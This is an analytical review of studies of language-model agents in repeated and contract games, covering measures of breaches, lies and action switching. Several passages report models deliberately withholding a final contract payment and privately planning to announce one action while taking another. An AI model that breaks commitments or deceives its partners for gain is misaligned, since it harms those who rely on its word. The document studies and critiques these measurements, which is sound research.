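- The rational exploiter does whatever earns the most against a complier. In ContractSim, it pays nothing or delivers nothing from the start, because the complier will carry on regardless.
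- The rational conditional complier keeps to the contract until the other side breaches it, and then pays or delivers nothing for the rest of the game.

These rules are close relatives of always cooperate, always defect and grim trigger. The main scores depend on whether the other side has already breached:

unilateral defection = (games in which the agent breaches without having suffered a breach) ÷ (games in which it could do so)

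conditional compliance = (turns in which the agent complies before any breach by the other side) ÷ (its turns before any such breach)

exploited compliance = (turns in which the agent complies after a breach by the other side) ÷ (its turns after that breach)

The unilateral defection score distinguishes defecting first from retaliating. A low exploited compliance score is desirable because it means that a supplier stops cooking for a customer who doesn't pay. None of the scores measures the size of a breach. Unless the contract allows for shortfalls, a supplier breaches it whether it delivers one soup too few or none at all.

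### One missed payment in six

The models breached first in 16 to 90 per cent of games against the conditional complier. The table shows the lowest and highest rates, the supplier cases between them and, for comparison, the conditional complier's own results in each role.

| Agent and role | Conditional compliance (turns) | Unilateral defection (games) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, customer | 83% | 90% | $366 |
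| Conditional complier, customer | 100% | 0% | $344 |
| Claude Opus 5, supplier | 85% | 42% | $54 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, supplier | 88% | 29% | $55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, supplier | 96% | 16% | $41 |
| Conditional complier, supplier | 99% | 3% | $49 |

The conditional complier falls short in 3 per cent of games as a supplier because too few ingredients sometimes arrive, so even a supplier that tries its best will not score zero.

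As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol typically paid until all the food had arrived and then kept the last instalment. This is how it could comply in 83 per cent of its turns and still breach in 90 per cent of its games. Each game has six payments, so a customer that makes the first five in full and withholds the sixth complies in 5/6 of its turns, or 83 per cent, but breaches the contract.

The turn-based rate on its own could not have revealed this pattern. Here are three imaginary customers who all comply in 83 per cent of their turns, assuming that the supplier never reacts:

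| Customer's behaviour | Turns in compliance | Games with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the last payment in every game | 83% | 100% |
| Withholds each payment with a probability of one in six | 83% | 67% |
| Pays nothing in one game out of six and everything in the others | 83% | 17% |

If the instalments are equal, all three withhold a sixth of the money they owe. A supplier can use the rate per turn to estimate how likely a given instalment is to arrive, and the rate per game to estimate how likely the customer is to complete a contract. Claude Opus 5 as a supplier had nearly the same breach rate per turn as GPT-5.6-Sol as a customer, but fewer than half as many games with a breach, so its missed deliveries were concentrated in fewer games. Retaliation would produce this pattern, because the conditional complier stops paying after the first missed delivery and the supplier then has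 no reason to cook.

The withheld payment falls due in week 11, after the last delivery in week 10, so the supplier has nothing left to withhold in return. The customer is in the same position as a player in the last round of a game of known length. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge that conditional compliance cannot deter a breach this late. A supplier that foresaw the breach could refuse to sign, but only if the loss made the whole deal worse than no deal.

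GPT-5.6-Sol was also the hardest model to exploit. As a supplier facing a customer who never paid, it bought no ingredients and lost nothing. Against the same customer, Claude Opus 5 complied in 10 per cent of its turns and lost an average of $19.60, while Gemini 3.6 Flash complied in 6 per cent and lost $11.40. As a customer, Claude kept paying in 22 per cent of its turns after the supplier had failed to deliver. A model that protects its own payoff can do well on exploited compliance and badly on unilateral defection, so a single trustworthiness score would hide the difference.

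### Difficulty and instructions

Some agents might break contracts because they are unable to fulfil them. Sajja and colleagues tested this by varying a careful supplier's chance of fulfilling the contract from 55 to 95 per cent. Averaged over the models, unilateral defection stayed much the same across that range, and also when the contracts included clauses that excused or repaired a shortfall. Inability is an even weaker explanation for breaches by customers, who only have to pay. A faulty reply could still look like a breach, since the software records a payment or delivery of zero after three unusable answers.

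The goal set in the prompt is a more likely explanation for the defection. A customer that withholds the last payment is following its instruction to maximise its score. Sajja and colleagues therefore ran the games again with an extra sentence in the prompt. One version told the model to avoid breaching the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. Another told it that the game was repeated and that a breach might cost it future contracts with the same partner. Defection fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The lowest rate was no higher than the conditional complier's rate as a supplier.

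The models earned less when they complied with their contracts. With both sentences in the prompt, the customers' scores fell towards that of the conditional complier, which means that much of their earlier advantage had come from breaches. Gemini 3.6 Flash stayed ahead as a customer only because it continued to defect. The suppliers' scores fell well below the conditional complier's, possibly in part because a supplier has to buy spare ingredients to be sure of delivering.

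The sentence about repetition also changes which choice is the more profitable. Sajja and colleagues prove that if the same two parties repeat a contract indefinitely and each can see the other's breaches, both can keep to it in equilibrium as long as they value the next contract, relative to the current one, by at least

(T − R) ÷ (T − P)

Here T is the payoff for breaching against a complier, R the payoff when both comply and P the payoff when both breach. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is one half, the same as for cooperation with grim trigger. It is much lower for a customer that withholds only the last payment. If T is GPT-5.6-Sol's average of $366, R the conditional complier's $344 and P the untouched budget of $200, the threshold is 22/166, or about 0.13. Withholding the last instalment would then be profitable only if the customer cared very little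 about the next contract.

Only the prompt changed, and no further contract followed. The drop in defection therefore shows that the models responded to a stated consequence, and their low defection rates under the new prompt don't establish a fixed tendency to keep agreements.

### Deliberate and accidental breaches

All the models in ContractSim wrote out their reasoning before they acted, and Sajja and colleagues used a language model to help judge from this text which breaches were deliberate. Their analysis, which they call preliminary, classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6 per cent of suppliers'.

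That gap is expected given the two roles. A customer with money in its budget can hardly underpay by accident, but a supplier can order enough ingredients and receive only half of them, so a supplier's unilateral defection rate partly measures how well it manages stock. If the suppliers' share holds for their games against the conditional complier, they breached deliberately in about 16 per cent of those games, compared with an average of 29 per cent for breaches of all kinds.

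Some suppliers' breaches were calculated. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered everything it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then worked out that it would lose less money by giving up those payments than by cooking, and stopped delivering.

For customers, the record of moves supports the same conclusion even without reasoning text. GPT-5.6-Sol had shown that it could pay, stopped when it had nothing more to gain, and earned more as a result. Accidental missed payments would not fall so regularly on the last of six. This is good evidence that the breach was a choice, but it doesn't show that the model meant to mislead anyone, since it had neither negotiated the contract nor promised to honour it.

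### Private plans and public announcements

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own promises. Five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first privately wrote down which action it intended to take and which it would announce. The agents then announced their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, they all chose their real actions in private. The announcements were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. After each round, every agent saw all the choices and payoffs and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5.

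Shi and colleagues count a broken commitment whenever the action differs from the announcement. They then use the plan to ask whether the agent had prepared the break:

premeditation rate = (broken announcements that already differed from the private plan) ÷ (all broken announcements)

An agent that plans to defect, announces cooperation and then defects adds to both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction. An agent that plans and announces cooperation but defects after seeing the others' announcements adds only to the denominator. In a game with two actions, if an agent's plan and action both differ from its announcement, the action must match the plan. But three of the games have six actions, so an agent can plan one action, announce another and take a third. The printed formula counts such cases in the numerator, although the paper's text excludes them.

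The rates of broken announcements varied more between games than between models. Claude-Opus-4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member, but broke 61.9 per cent in one where a single volunteer has to make a sacrifice for everyone. In some games, GPT-5.2 already planned to break nearly all of its broken announcements when it made them. In the volunteer game, this was true of only 4.5 per cent, and the model mostly changed its plan after the announcement.

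### Two kinds of broken promise

The Diner's Dilemma is the clearest example of why such rates should not be read as exploitation. Five diners agree to split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives $10 worth of enjoyment and costs $8, and the cheap dish gives $5 worth and costs $2. A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains $5 of enjoyment and pays a fifth of the extra $6, or $1.20, and so is $3.80 better off whatever the others order. Each of the other four is $1.20 worse off. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. The game is therefore a five-player prisoner's dilemma in which the cheap dish is the cooperative choice.

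These are the results for groups in which all five agents ran on the same model:

| | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Broken announcements | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Premeditation rate | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Usual announcement | Cheap | Expensive |
| Usual order | Expensive | Cheap |
| Average payoff | $2.00 | $2.99 |
| Average trust in the others (1 to 5) | 1.17 | 1.07 |

Agents running on both models broke almost every announcement they made, and they had almost always planned to. The GPT agents promised to save money and then ordered the costly dish, while the Llama agents announced the costly dish and then ordered the cheap one. By ordering the cheap dish in nearly every round, the Llama agents cooperated almost perfectly and earned close to the most the group could earn. Yet they gave one another close to the lowest possible trust score, which the prompt defined as meaning that an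 agent "will definitely defect/lie".

A falling rate of broken promises can also make agents look more cooperative than they are. Claude-Opus-4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6 per cent in the second. Its average payoff stayed at $2.00 because the agents kept ordering the expensive dish but began to announce it truthfully. When Shi and colleagues put a Claude agent among four GPT agents, trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 over the game without any gain in cooperation. The trust scores reflected how well an agent's announcements predicted its orders, so an agent that consistently defected as announced earned a high score.

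### Who ends up with more

Shi and colleagues measured exploitation directly by mixing models within a group and comparing their earnings. Their measure, payoff asymmetry, is the minority model's average payoff minus the majority model's. One Llama agent among four GPT agents earned $0.82 a round while the GPT agents averaged $2.37, an asymmetry of −$1.55. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned $0.02 a round while the Claude agents averaged $2.62, an asymmetry of −$2.60.

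In the Diner's Dilemma, all five diners split the bill equally, so two diners' payoffs in a round differ only if they order different dishes, and then by the $5 difference in enjoyment. The gap between two models is therefore 5 times the difference in how often they ordered the expensive dish. A gap of −1.55 means a difference of 31 percentage points, and −2.60 means 52 points. The payoffs imply that the majority agents ordered the expensive dish in practically every round. Llama ordered it in about 69 per cent of rounds among GPT agents and about 48 per cent among Claude agents, and it lost money in the rounds when it cooperated by ordering the cheap dish.

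This calculation doesn't use announcements, so the gap cannot show that anyone was deceived. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models treat announcements. They say Llama follows them as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. Their other figures fit this explanation poorly. In the group with four Claude agents, Llama's orders matched the majority's announcements 55 per cent of the time, while the majority's orders matched Llama's announcements 80 per cent of the time. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents came out $2.85 a round ahead.

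An agent can also earn much more than the others without making them worse off. In the El Farol Bar game, each agent goes to a bar or stays at home. Those who go earn $10 if fewer than half the group go and lose $5 otherwise, while those who stay at home earn nothing. One Claude agent in a group with four Llama agents earned $8.55 a round, $8.51 more than the others. This is the largest gap in the paper's full results, although its text describes the gaps in this game as minimal. The Llama agents mostly stayed at home, so they lost nothing when Claude went out. They earned no more in groups without Claude, where they averaged $0.01.

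The worse-off player's earnings should be compared with what that player could otherwise have earned. In the Diner's Dilemma, this comparison suggests a loss for the Llama agent playing with four Claude agents. It earned $0.02 a round and could have earned $2.00 by always ordering the expensive dish, as the Claude agents did. With four other Llama agents, it would have earned about $2.99.

### Counting only the available lies

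A companion paper, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), classifies each broken announcement by who gains from it. Nine models played single-round versions of the same six games, one model at a time. The prompt assigned each model's announcement and stated what the other players had announced, so that every model faced the same cases. On average, the models' actions differed from their assigned announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases.

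The paper calls every such difference a lie. It sorts lies by their effect on the model's payoff and on the group, assuming everyone else does as announced. A selfish lie helps the model and harms the group. A win-win lie helps the model without harming the group, an altruistic lie helps the group without helping the model, and a sabotaging lie helps neither.

In one of the paper's examples, a lie can benefit everyone. Three fishermen share a lake, and if they catch more than nine fish in total, the lake collapses and everyone earns nothing. The model, playing one of the fishermen, has announced a catch of two, and the others have announced four each. If the model keeps its word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If it catches only one, it keeps that fish and the others keep their eight.

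Games differ in which lies they make possible. In the Diner's Dilemma, every profitable lie harms the others, so a model cannot tell a win-win lie there however much it would like to. The paper therefore divides by opportunities:

opportunity-based rate = (lies of a given kind) ÷ (cases in which a lie of that kind was possible)

Of the cases that allowed each type of lie, models told win-win lies in 72.9 per cent, selfish lies in 38.4 per cent, altruistic lies in 27.7 per cent and sabotaging lies in 19.3 per cent. The paper calls all four figures "exploitation rates", but only the selfish rate comes close to exploitation in the ordinary sense. The rates for the two types of lie that benefit the liar, win-win and selfish, suggest that the models were more willing to break an announcement when doing so harmed nobody else, though part of the gap may arise because the two types of opportunity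 occur in different games.

In the three-player Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 both lied in 50 per cent of cases, GPT-5 always selfishly and DeepSeek always altruistically. A selfish lie is possible only when the model's assigned announcement is the cheap dish, which happens in three of the six cases. To produce these results, GPT-5 must have ordered the expensive dish in all six cases and DeepSeek the cheap dish in all six. Dividing selfish lies by opportunities therefore gives GPT-5 a rate of 3/3 instead of 50 per cent, and DeepSeek a rate of 0/3.

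This arithmetic also shows that neither model's order depended on its announcement. A player that ignores the announcement and always orders the same dish will "lie" in exactly half the cases, because the experimenters assigned the other dish that often. Similarly, in a game about contributions to a common pool, a player that always gives nothing contradicts five of the six possible announcements, which matches GPT-5's lying rate of 83 per cent. In cases like these, the overall lying rate depends more on the list of announcements than on the model's attitude to promises.

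The categories assume that the other players keep their word, so they can misclassify a lie. In the volunteer game, a model may announce that it will volunteer and then not do so because it expects someone else to step in. If nobody else had announced that they would volunteer, the paper classes the lie as sabotage, even though the model may have lied for its own benefit.

### Evidence of intent

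The two papers on announcements seem to reach opposite conclusions about intent. In *When Agents Lie*, over 90 per cent of broken announcements were premeditated in the conditions where they were most numerous. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a language model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 lies for awareness of breaking a promise, and most of the models being rated usually showed little sign of it. In the three-player games, 86 per cent of GPT-5-mini's lies came with reasoning that never mentioned the announcement.

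The papers tested different models and prompted them for different text. In *When Agents Lie*, the prompt for the private plan asked which action the agent would take and, separately, what it would say in public, so an agent that intended to say one thing and do another could write that down. In the companion paper, the prompt asked for an action with brief reasoning, and the model had never made the announcement itself. A short calculation of the best payoff is a reasonable response to that prompt, so a response that doesn't mention the announcement is weak evidence that the model overlooked it. The companion paper also notes that some companies filter their models' reasoning before releasing it, so a judge may not see all of it.

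Suppose an agent writes in private that it will order the expensive dish, announces that it will order the cheap one, and then orders the expensive one. Because the agent wrote its plan before the announcement, the plan rules out one innocent explanation, that the agent meant what it announced and changed its mind after hearing the others.

The plan is much weaker evidence that an intention caused the action. The software showed each agent its plan again before the agent made its announcement, and once more before it acted. Language models tend to continue a text consistently, so repeating the plan may have helped produce the match that the premeditation rate counts. Shi and colleagues describe the plans as self-reports that may not reflect how the model actually chooses, and warn against using their rates to estimate deception outside the conditions they tested.

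A model's stated reasoning can contradict the choice it accompanies. In an example from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a Qwen model in the fishing game was assigned to announce that it would catch no fish. The model argued for keeping that commitment and concluded that catching none was best, but its recorded catch was five. Either the explanation did not match the model's choice, or the software paired the explanation with the wrong choice. The judge still scored the text for awareness.

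An agent can plan to break a promise without trying to gain at someone else's expense. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama's broken promises were as premeditated as GPT's, but they kept everyone's bill down. To call a broken promise exploitative, a researcher needs to know at least what the agent did, what it gained and what the others lost, none of which can be learned from the plan.

Experimenters could test whether written plans influence actions by hiding or editing the plans. If agents still carry out a plan they can no longer see when they act, its presence in the prompt doesn't explain why the action matches the plan. If replacing "expensive" with "cheap" in an agent's plan also changes its order, the written plan affects the choice. Either result would be better evidence of what produces the broken promise than agreement between two pieces of the model's own text, though neither would establish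 whether a model has intentions as people do.

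## Action switching in ten-round games between models

Messages between agents can change how often they switch actions, as well as whether they keep their word. Lorè and colleagues measured this with the switching rate, the share of rounds in which an agent acts differently than it did in the previous round. They tested four open-weight models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3. Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself, and neither player knew when the game would end.

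The prompts named the two actions A and B. The pairs played four games, with these points for the agent:

| Game | Both play A | Agent A, partner B | Agent B, partner A | Both play B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A is cooperation and B is defection. In Snowdrift, an agent does best by choosing the opposite of its partner's action, and in Stag Hunt by choosing the same one. Harmony has no conflict, since A earns more whatever the partner does.

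Each prompt also set the game in one of six situations: a neutral interaction, a contest between firms, talks on environmental policy, a friendship, a project between colleagues or diplomacy between nations. In all six, agents were instructed to maximise their own score. In half the pairs, the agents sent each other one short sentence before every move. They were instructed not to reveal their choice of action in it, so the messages were not promises they could later break. The plan was for 100 pairs for every combination of model, game, situation and message condition, or 19,200 pairs in total.

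Agents switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Lorè and colleagues compared the two conditions in each of the 96 combinations of model, game and situation. Messages clearly reduced switching in 71 combinations, clearly increased it in five and made no clear difference in the other 20. These results hold whether or not the 39 pairs in which the software received an unusable answer are included.

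| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Comparisons with less switching | Comparisons with more switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 94% | 11% | 24 of 24 | 0 |
| Granite 3.3 | 92% | 18% | 24 of 24 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 | 32% | 17% | 13 of 24 | 3 |
| Falcon 3 | 37% | 29% | 10 of 24 | 2 |

The average switching rate of 63.8 per cent combines two models that switched almost every time with two that switched about a third of the time, so no model's own rate was close to it. All five reversals came from Gemma and Falcon, in the games about friends or colleagues.

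Qwen's and Granite's rates were high because most of their agents alternated throughout the game. In games without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen's agents and 83.2 per cent of Granite's changed their action at all nine transitions.

### How much switching chance would produce

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in every round, and its earlier choices have no influence on its next one. It can switch by cooperating and then defecting, which has probability p(1 − p), or by defecting and then cooperating, which has probability (1 − p)p. Its expected switching rate is therefore

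2p(1 − p)

An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p, independently in each round, is expected to switch actions in 2p(1 − p) of transitions between rounds. This rate is 50 per cent when p is 0.5, 42 per cent when p is 0.7 and 18 per cent when p is 0.9. It cannot exceed 50 per cent, because p(1 − p) is never larger than one quarter.

Lorè and colleagues extend the formula to agents whose adjacent actions are related:

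S = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

Here S is the switching rate and ρ is the correlation between consecutive actions, which is 1 if they always match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always differ. The formula follows because the probabilities of cooperating then defecting and of defecting then cooperating are each (1 − ρ) times what they would be if consecutive actions were unrelated. The formula assumes that p and ρ stay the same throughout the game.

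Because 2p(1 − p) is at most one half, S can exceed one half only if 1 − ρ is greater than 1, meaning ρ is negative. A switching rate above one half therefore shows a tendency to alternate even if p is unknown. A lower rate is ambiguous unless p is known. An agent that cooperates half the time and switches in 40 per cent of transitions has a ρ of 0.2, so it tends to repeat its previous action. An agent that repeats the pattern CCCCD also switches in 40 per cent of transitions, but it cooperates 80 per cent of the time and its ρ is −0.25.

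Comparing each rate with its chance level makes the prisoner's dilemma results easier to read. The chance levels here come from putting each model's overall cooperation rate into 2p(1 − p):

| Model | Switching without messages | Chance level | Switching with messages | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 85.2% | 49.2% | 13.1% | 17.1% |
| Granite 3.3 | 95.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% | 36.9% |
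| Gemma 2 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 21.5% | 29.1% |
| Falcon 3 | 52.3% | 41.6% | 35.5% | 32.3% |

Without messages, all four models switched more often than they would have if each choice were independent, though Gemma did so only slightly. With messages, Qwen cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds, up from 44 per cent without them. An agent that cooperated independently in 91 per cent of rounds would switch in about 17 per cent of transitions, close to Qwen's 13 per cent. Qwen's low switching rate with messages therefore mostly reflects how often it cooperated.

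The chance levels are upper limits, because agents differ in how often they cooperate. If half the agents always cooperated and half always defected, the overall cooperation rate and the chance level would both be 50 per cent, but no agent would ever switch. A switching rate below the chance level may therefore come from differences between agents.

### Alternating in step

An agent has no reason to play B in Harmony, but without messages, Qwen switched actions between rounds 99.8 per cent of the time. In 591 of 600 Qwen pairs, both agents switched every round. In 73 per cent of those pairs, both played A in one round and B in the next, averaging 2.5 points each. In the rest, one played A whenever the other played B, and they averaged 2 points each. They would have averaged 5 points each if both had always played A.

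Two tit-for-tat players could not have produced the pairs that moved in step. If they start with the same action, they repeat it for the rest of the game, and if they start with different actions, they swap them every round and are never in step. Turn-taking doesn't explain the pattern either. In Snowdrift, two agents that take turns playing B average (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 points a round, as much as if both always played A. But 88 per cent of the perfectly alternating Qwen pairs in Snowdrift moved in step, averaging 1.5 points.

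A simpler rule, that each agent plays the opposite of its own last action, fits both kinds of pair. Two agents that follow it choose the same action every round if they began with the same action, and different actions every round if they didn't.

### Drift and randomness

A recorded switch can come from a model that changed its preference or from one whose choice was close to a coin toss. To tell these apart, Lorè and colleagues read the probabilities that a model gives to A and B before the software picks one of them. If the probability of A is p₁ in one round and p₂ in the next, the expected rate of switching is

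p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

which they rearrange into two parts:

(p₂ − p₁)² + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]

The squared term is the drift, meaning how far the model's preference moved between the rounds. The term in square brackets is the randomness of the two choices. Here are four examples:

| p₁ | p₂ | Drift | Randomness | Expected switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
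| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The two middle rows have the same expected switching, although only one involves a change of preference. The first and last rows have equal randomness and differ only in drift.

Lorè and colleagues used this split to measure a message's immediate effect. They replayed decisions from games with messages, changing only the latest message. In Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Of this, 4.2 points came from less drift and 8.7 from less randomness.

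Four irrelevant sentences, beginning "The sky is blue", lowered Qwen's expected switching by 7.4 points, nearly all because its choices became less random. More than half of the real message's immediate effect could therefore come from the extra text, regardless of its content. But when the same sentences appeared as a message from the partner, they raised expected switching by 8.2 points.

The partner's latest message had almost no immediate effect on Granite, even though messages cut the model's switching from 92 to 18 per cent over whole games. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the effect builds up during the game. Their replay would not detect this, because the prompt still contained the earlier messages and the steadier play that followed them.

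### Intervening on the model's internal activity

Language models process a prompt through a stack of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Lorè and colleagues recorded these numbers in Qwen and Falcon after two kinds of message, one proposing mutual benefit and one putting the sender's own score first. They used the average difference between the two sets of numbers as a direction in the model's internal activity. They then ran new prisoner's dilemma games with messages and removed the component along that direction from one layer's numbers whenever the model chose an action, but not while it wrote messages.

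Removing the component at layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers raised switching from 6 to 70 per cent, but the individual choices stayed confident. Their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 for a certain choice between two actions to 0.693 for a coin toss, was 0.125. A choice with a 97 per cent preference for one action has about that entropy, and an agent that always held the same 97 per cent preference would switch in only about 6 per cent of transitions. Randomness therefore cannot account for the 70 per cent rate. Qwen often chose one action with near certainty and then chose the other with near certainty in the next round.

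The same treatment raised Falcon's switching by 58 points at layer 20. Removing the component from layers 2 to 18 did not reliably increase switching in either model.

It is less clear what the component represents. The two kinds of message favour different actions as well as different attitudes, so the component may partly encode a preference for A over B. Lorè and colleagues also didn't run whole games with a random component removed, so removing a different component of the same size might have a similar effect. Their result shows that steady play depends on activity in the later layers, but not whether messages steady the model through this particular component.

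### Why the order of actions matters

Some studies measure instability with the variance of results over rounds. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, present software for running games between language models, along with a set of scores for comparing them. One of these, variability over rounds, is meant to capture how much a model's strategy fluctuates across consecutive rounds:

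variability over rounds = (average, over versions of the game, of the variance across rounds) ÷ (the largest such average among the models)

Variance measures how far the values lie from their mean, regardless of their order. Take two agents, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection:

| Actions | Variance | Switches | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCCCCDDDDD | 0.25 | 1 | 1/9 |
| CDCDCDCDCD | 0.25 | 9 | 9/9 |

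The two agents' actions have the same variance, although the first agent switched actions once, perhaps because its partner had defected, and the second never played the same action twice in a row.

Averaging over games can hide even more. The formula has only one value for each round and version of the game, although the software ran every version many times, which suggests that the formula uses averages across games. If half the agents play CDCDCDCDCD and the other half play DCDCDCDCDC, average cooperation is 50 per cent in every round and its variance is zero, even though every agent keeps switching. The switching rate avoids this problem because it counts changes within each agent's own sequence.

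Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) reused the score in a follow-up on computer security, *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, to help developers pick the most stable models. If the score uses the penalties they collected from their games, an agent that cooperates in all ten rounds looks variable whenever its partner's actions vary. The formula also divides by the largest value, so the least stable model in each comparison scores 1 however stable it is, and scores from different sets of models are not comparable.

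### Switching as inconsistency

An agent with a high switching rate is not necessarily erratic. One that alternates perfectly is as predictable as one that never switches, because in both cases one move determines all the others. Lorè and colleagues therefore treat their measure as one of persistence, not of predictability in general.

A player following a fixed rule can look random. If its partner chooses by coin toss every round, a tit-for-tat player copies the partner's previous move, so on average it switches actions half the time, as the partner does. Yet someone who had seen the previous round could predict every move the tit-for-tat player makes.

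Another well-known rule, win-stay lose-shift, repeats an action that earned a high payoff (5 or 3) and changes one that earned a low payoff (1 or 0). Against a partner that always defects, both actions earn a low payoff, so the rule alternates between them in every round, as *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) points out. Its switching rate is then 100 per cent.

In some games, steady alternation is the best a pair can do. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) discusses the Battle of the Exes, in which two players earn nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, one earns 3 points and the other 2. If they take turns earning 3, they average 2.5 points each, which is efficient and fair, and each player switches actions every round.

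Low switching doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, since a model that always defects has a switching rate of zero and no variance in its actions. Lorè and colleagues therefore checked which actions their agents chose. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised the share of A, the cooperative action, by 23 percentage points and the average payoff from 2.34 to 2.74 points a round, so the steadier play was also more cooperative.

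In all four games, however, the best steady action for the pair was labelled A and came first in the instructions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models in repeated games gave too much probability to the letter A, even after the researchers reversed the order of the labels. A preference for one letter would produce steady play, so it can't explain alternation. It could explain part of the move towards A when messages were present, but Lorè and colleagues didn't test this by swapping the labels.

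### Responsive and unexplained switches

A more informative measure would separate switches that follow a change by the partner from those that don't:

responsive switching = (switches just after the partner changed its action) ÷ (rounds just after the partner changed its action)

unexplained switching = (switches just after the partner repeated its action) ÷ (rounds just after the partner repeated its action)

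The count starts in round 3, the first round in which an agent can see whether its partner's action changed between the previous two rounds. A ten-round game therefore contains eight chances to switch.

In the earlier worked example, the agent played CCCDCCCCCD against tit-for-tat, which answered with CCCCDCCCCC. Their ordinary switching rates, 3/9 and 2/9, are close together. The new measures separate them completely:

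| Player | Responsive switching | Unexplained switching |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0/2 | 3/6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2/2 | 0/6 |

Unfortunately, the separation fails for the pattern that was most common in Qwen. When two agents alternate, each one's partner changes its action every round, so every switch counts as responsive even if neither agent is paying any attention to the other. The measure needs the agent's own last action as well. These are the moves that three rules prescribe after each outcome of the prisoner's dilemma:

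| Previous round (agent, partner) | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Stay | Stay | Switch |
| Only the partner defected | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Only the agent defected | Switch | Stay | Switch |
| Both defected | Stay | Switch | Switch |

Only alternation calls for a switch after mutual cooperation, and that switch is an unprovoked defection. Two agents that both play CDCDCDCDCD have an unprovoked defection rate of 5/5 but an exploitation rate of zero, because they always defect in the same rounds.

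Published results often leave out part of this information. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, breaks down each model's actions by its partner's previous action but not by the model's own, so it doesn't show which actions were switches. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) instead reports what pairs of negotiating models did after successful rounds, in which they had not claimed more than was available. They repeated the same division after only 51.5 per cent of these rounds.

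Fitting whole sequences to known rules is also difficult, because short games often fit more than one rule. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a program to sort ten-round games into always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. If both players cooperate ten times, the record fits all of these rules except always defect. Huynh and colleagues added a check that assigns several labels to ambiguous games. But their list has no rule for simple alternation, so the program would have to file an alternating agent under one of the four.

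A switch can also follow a partner's change by coincidence. The most direct test is to change only the partner's last action in the recorded history and see whether the model's probabilities change. Lorè and colleagues did this for games with messages. Compared with a cooperative message, a self-interested one raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points after the partner had played A and lowered it by 24 points after the partner had played B. Gemma was therefore responding to its partner's behaviour as well as to the message. Running the same test on games without messages, or pairing Qwen with a partner that always plays A, would show how much of Qwen's alternation depends on its partner.

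### Alternation without a partner

Models can alternate when they have no partner to respond to. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six recent models to choose between two letters ten times in a row, each letter with a probability of one half. When the prompt listed their earlier choices, five of the six switched letters 80 to 99 per cent of the time. The sequences were also evenly split between the letters more often than expected by chance. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected from coin tosses.

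Without the list of earlier choices, 94 per cent of GPT-6 Luna's picks were the letter named first in the prompt's instruction about probabilities, which left little room for switching. With the list, that share fell to 55 per cent, and the model mostly alternated.

Older models had a similar tendency. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) tested six models on random sequences of two outcomes, described in eight ways, including coin tosses and the assignment of patients to treatments. All six alternated more often than expected by chance in every version. Large text collections like those used to train models contained hardly any coin-toss sequences, so the models are unlikely to have memorised it from examples.

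These results make it plausible that Qwen and Granite were avoiding their own last answer, an explanation that Lorè and colleagues also consider. But Foster's models alternated when the prompt specified an even split, and the Harmony prompt did not specify one. When Foster's prompt specified unequal probabilities, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the less likely letter only 5 times in 960 decisions, so seeing its earlier choices was not enough to make it alternate. Qwen alternated in Harmony even though the payoffs favoured A in every round.

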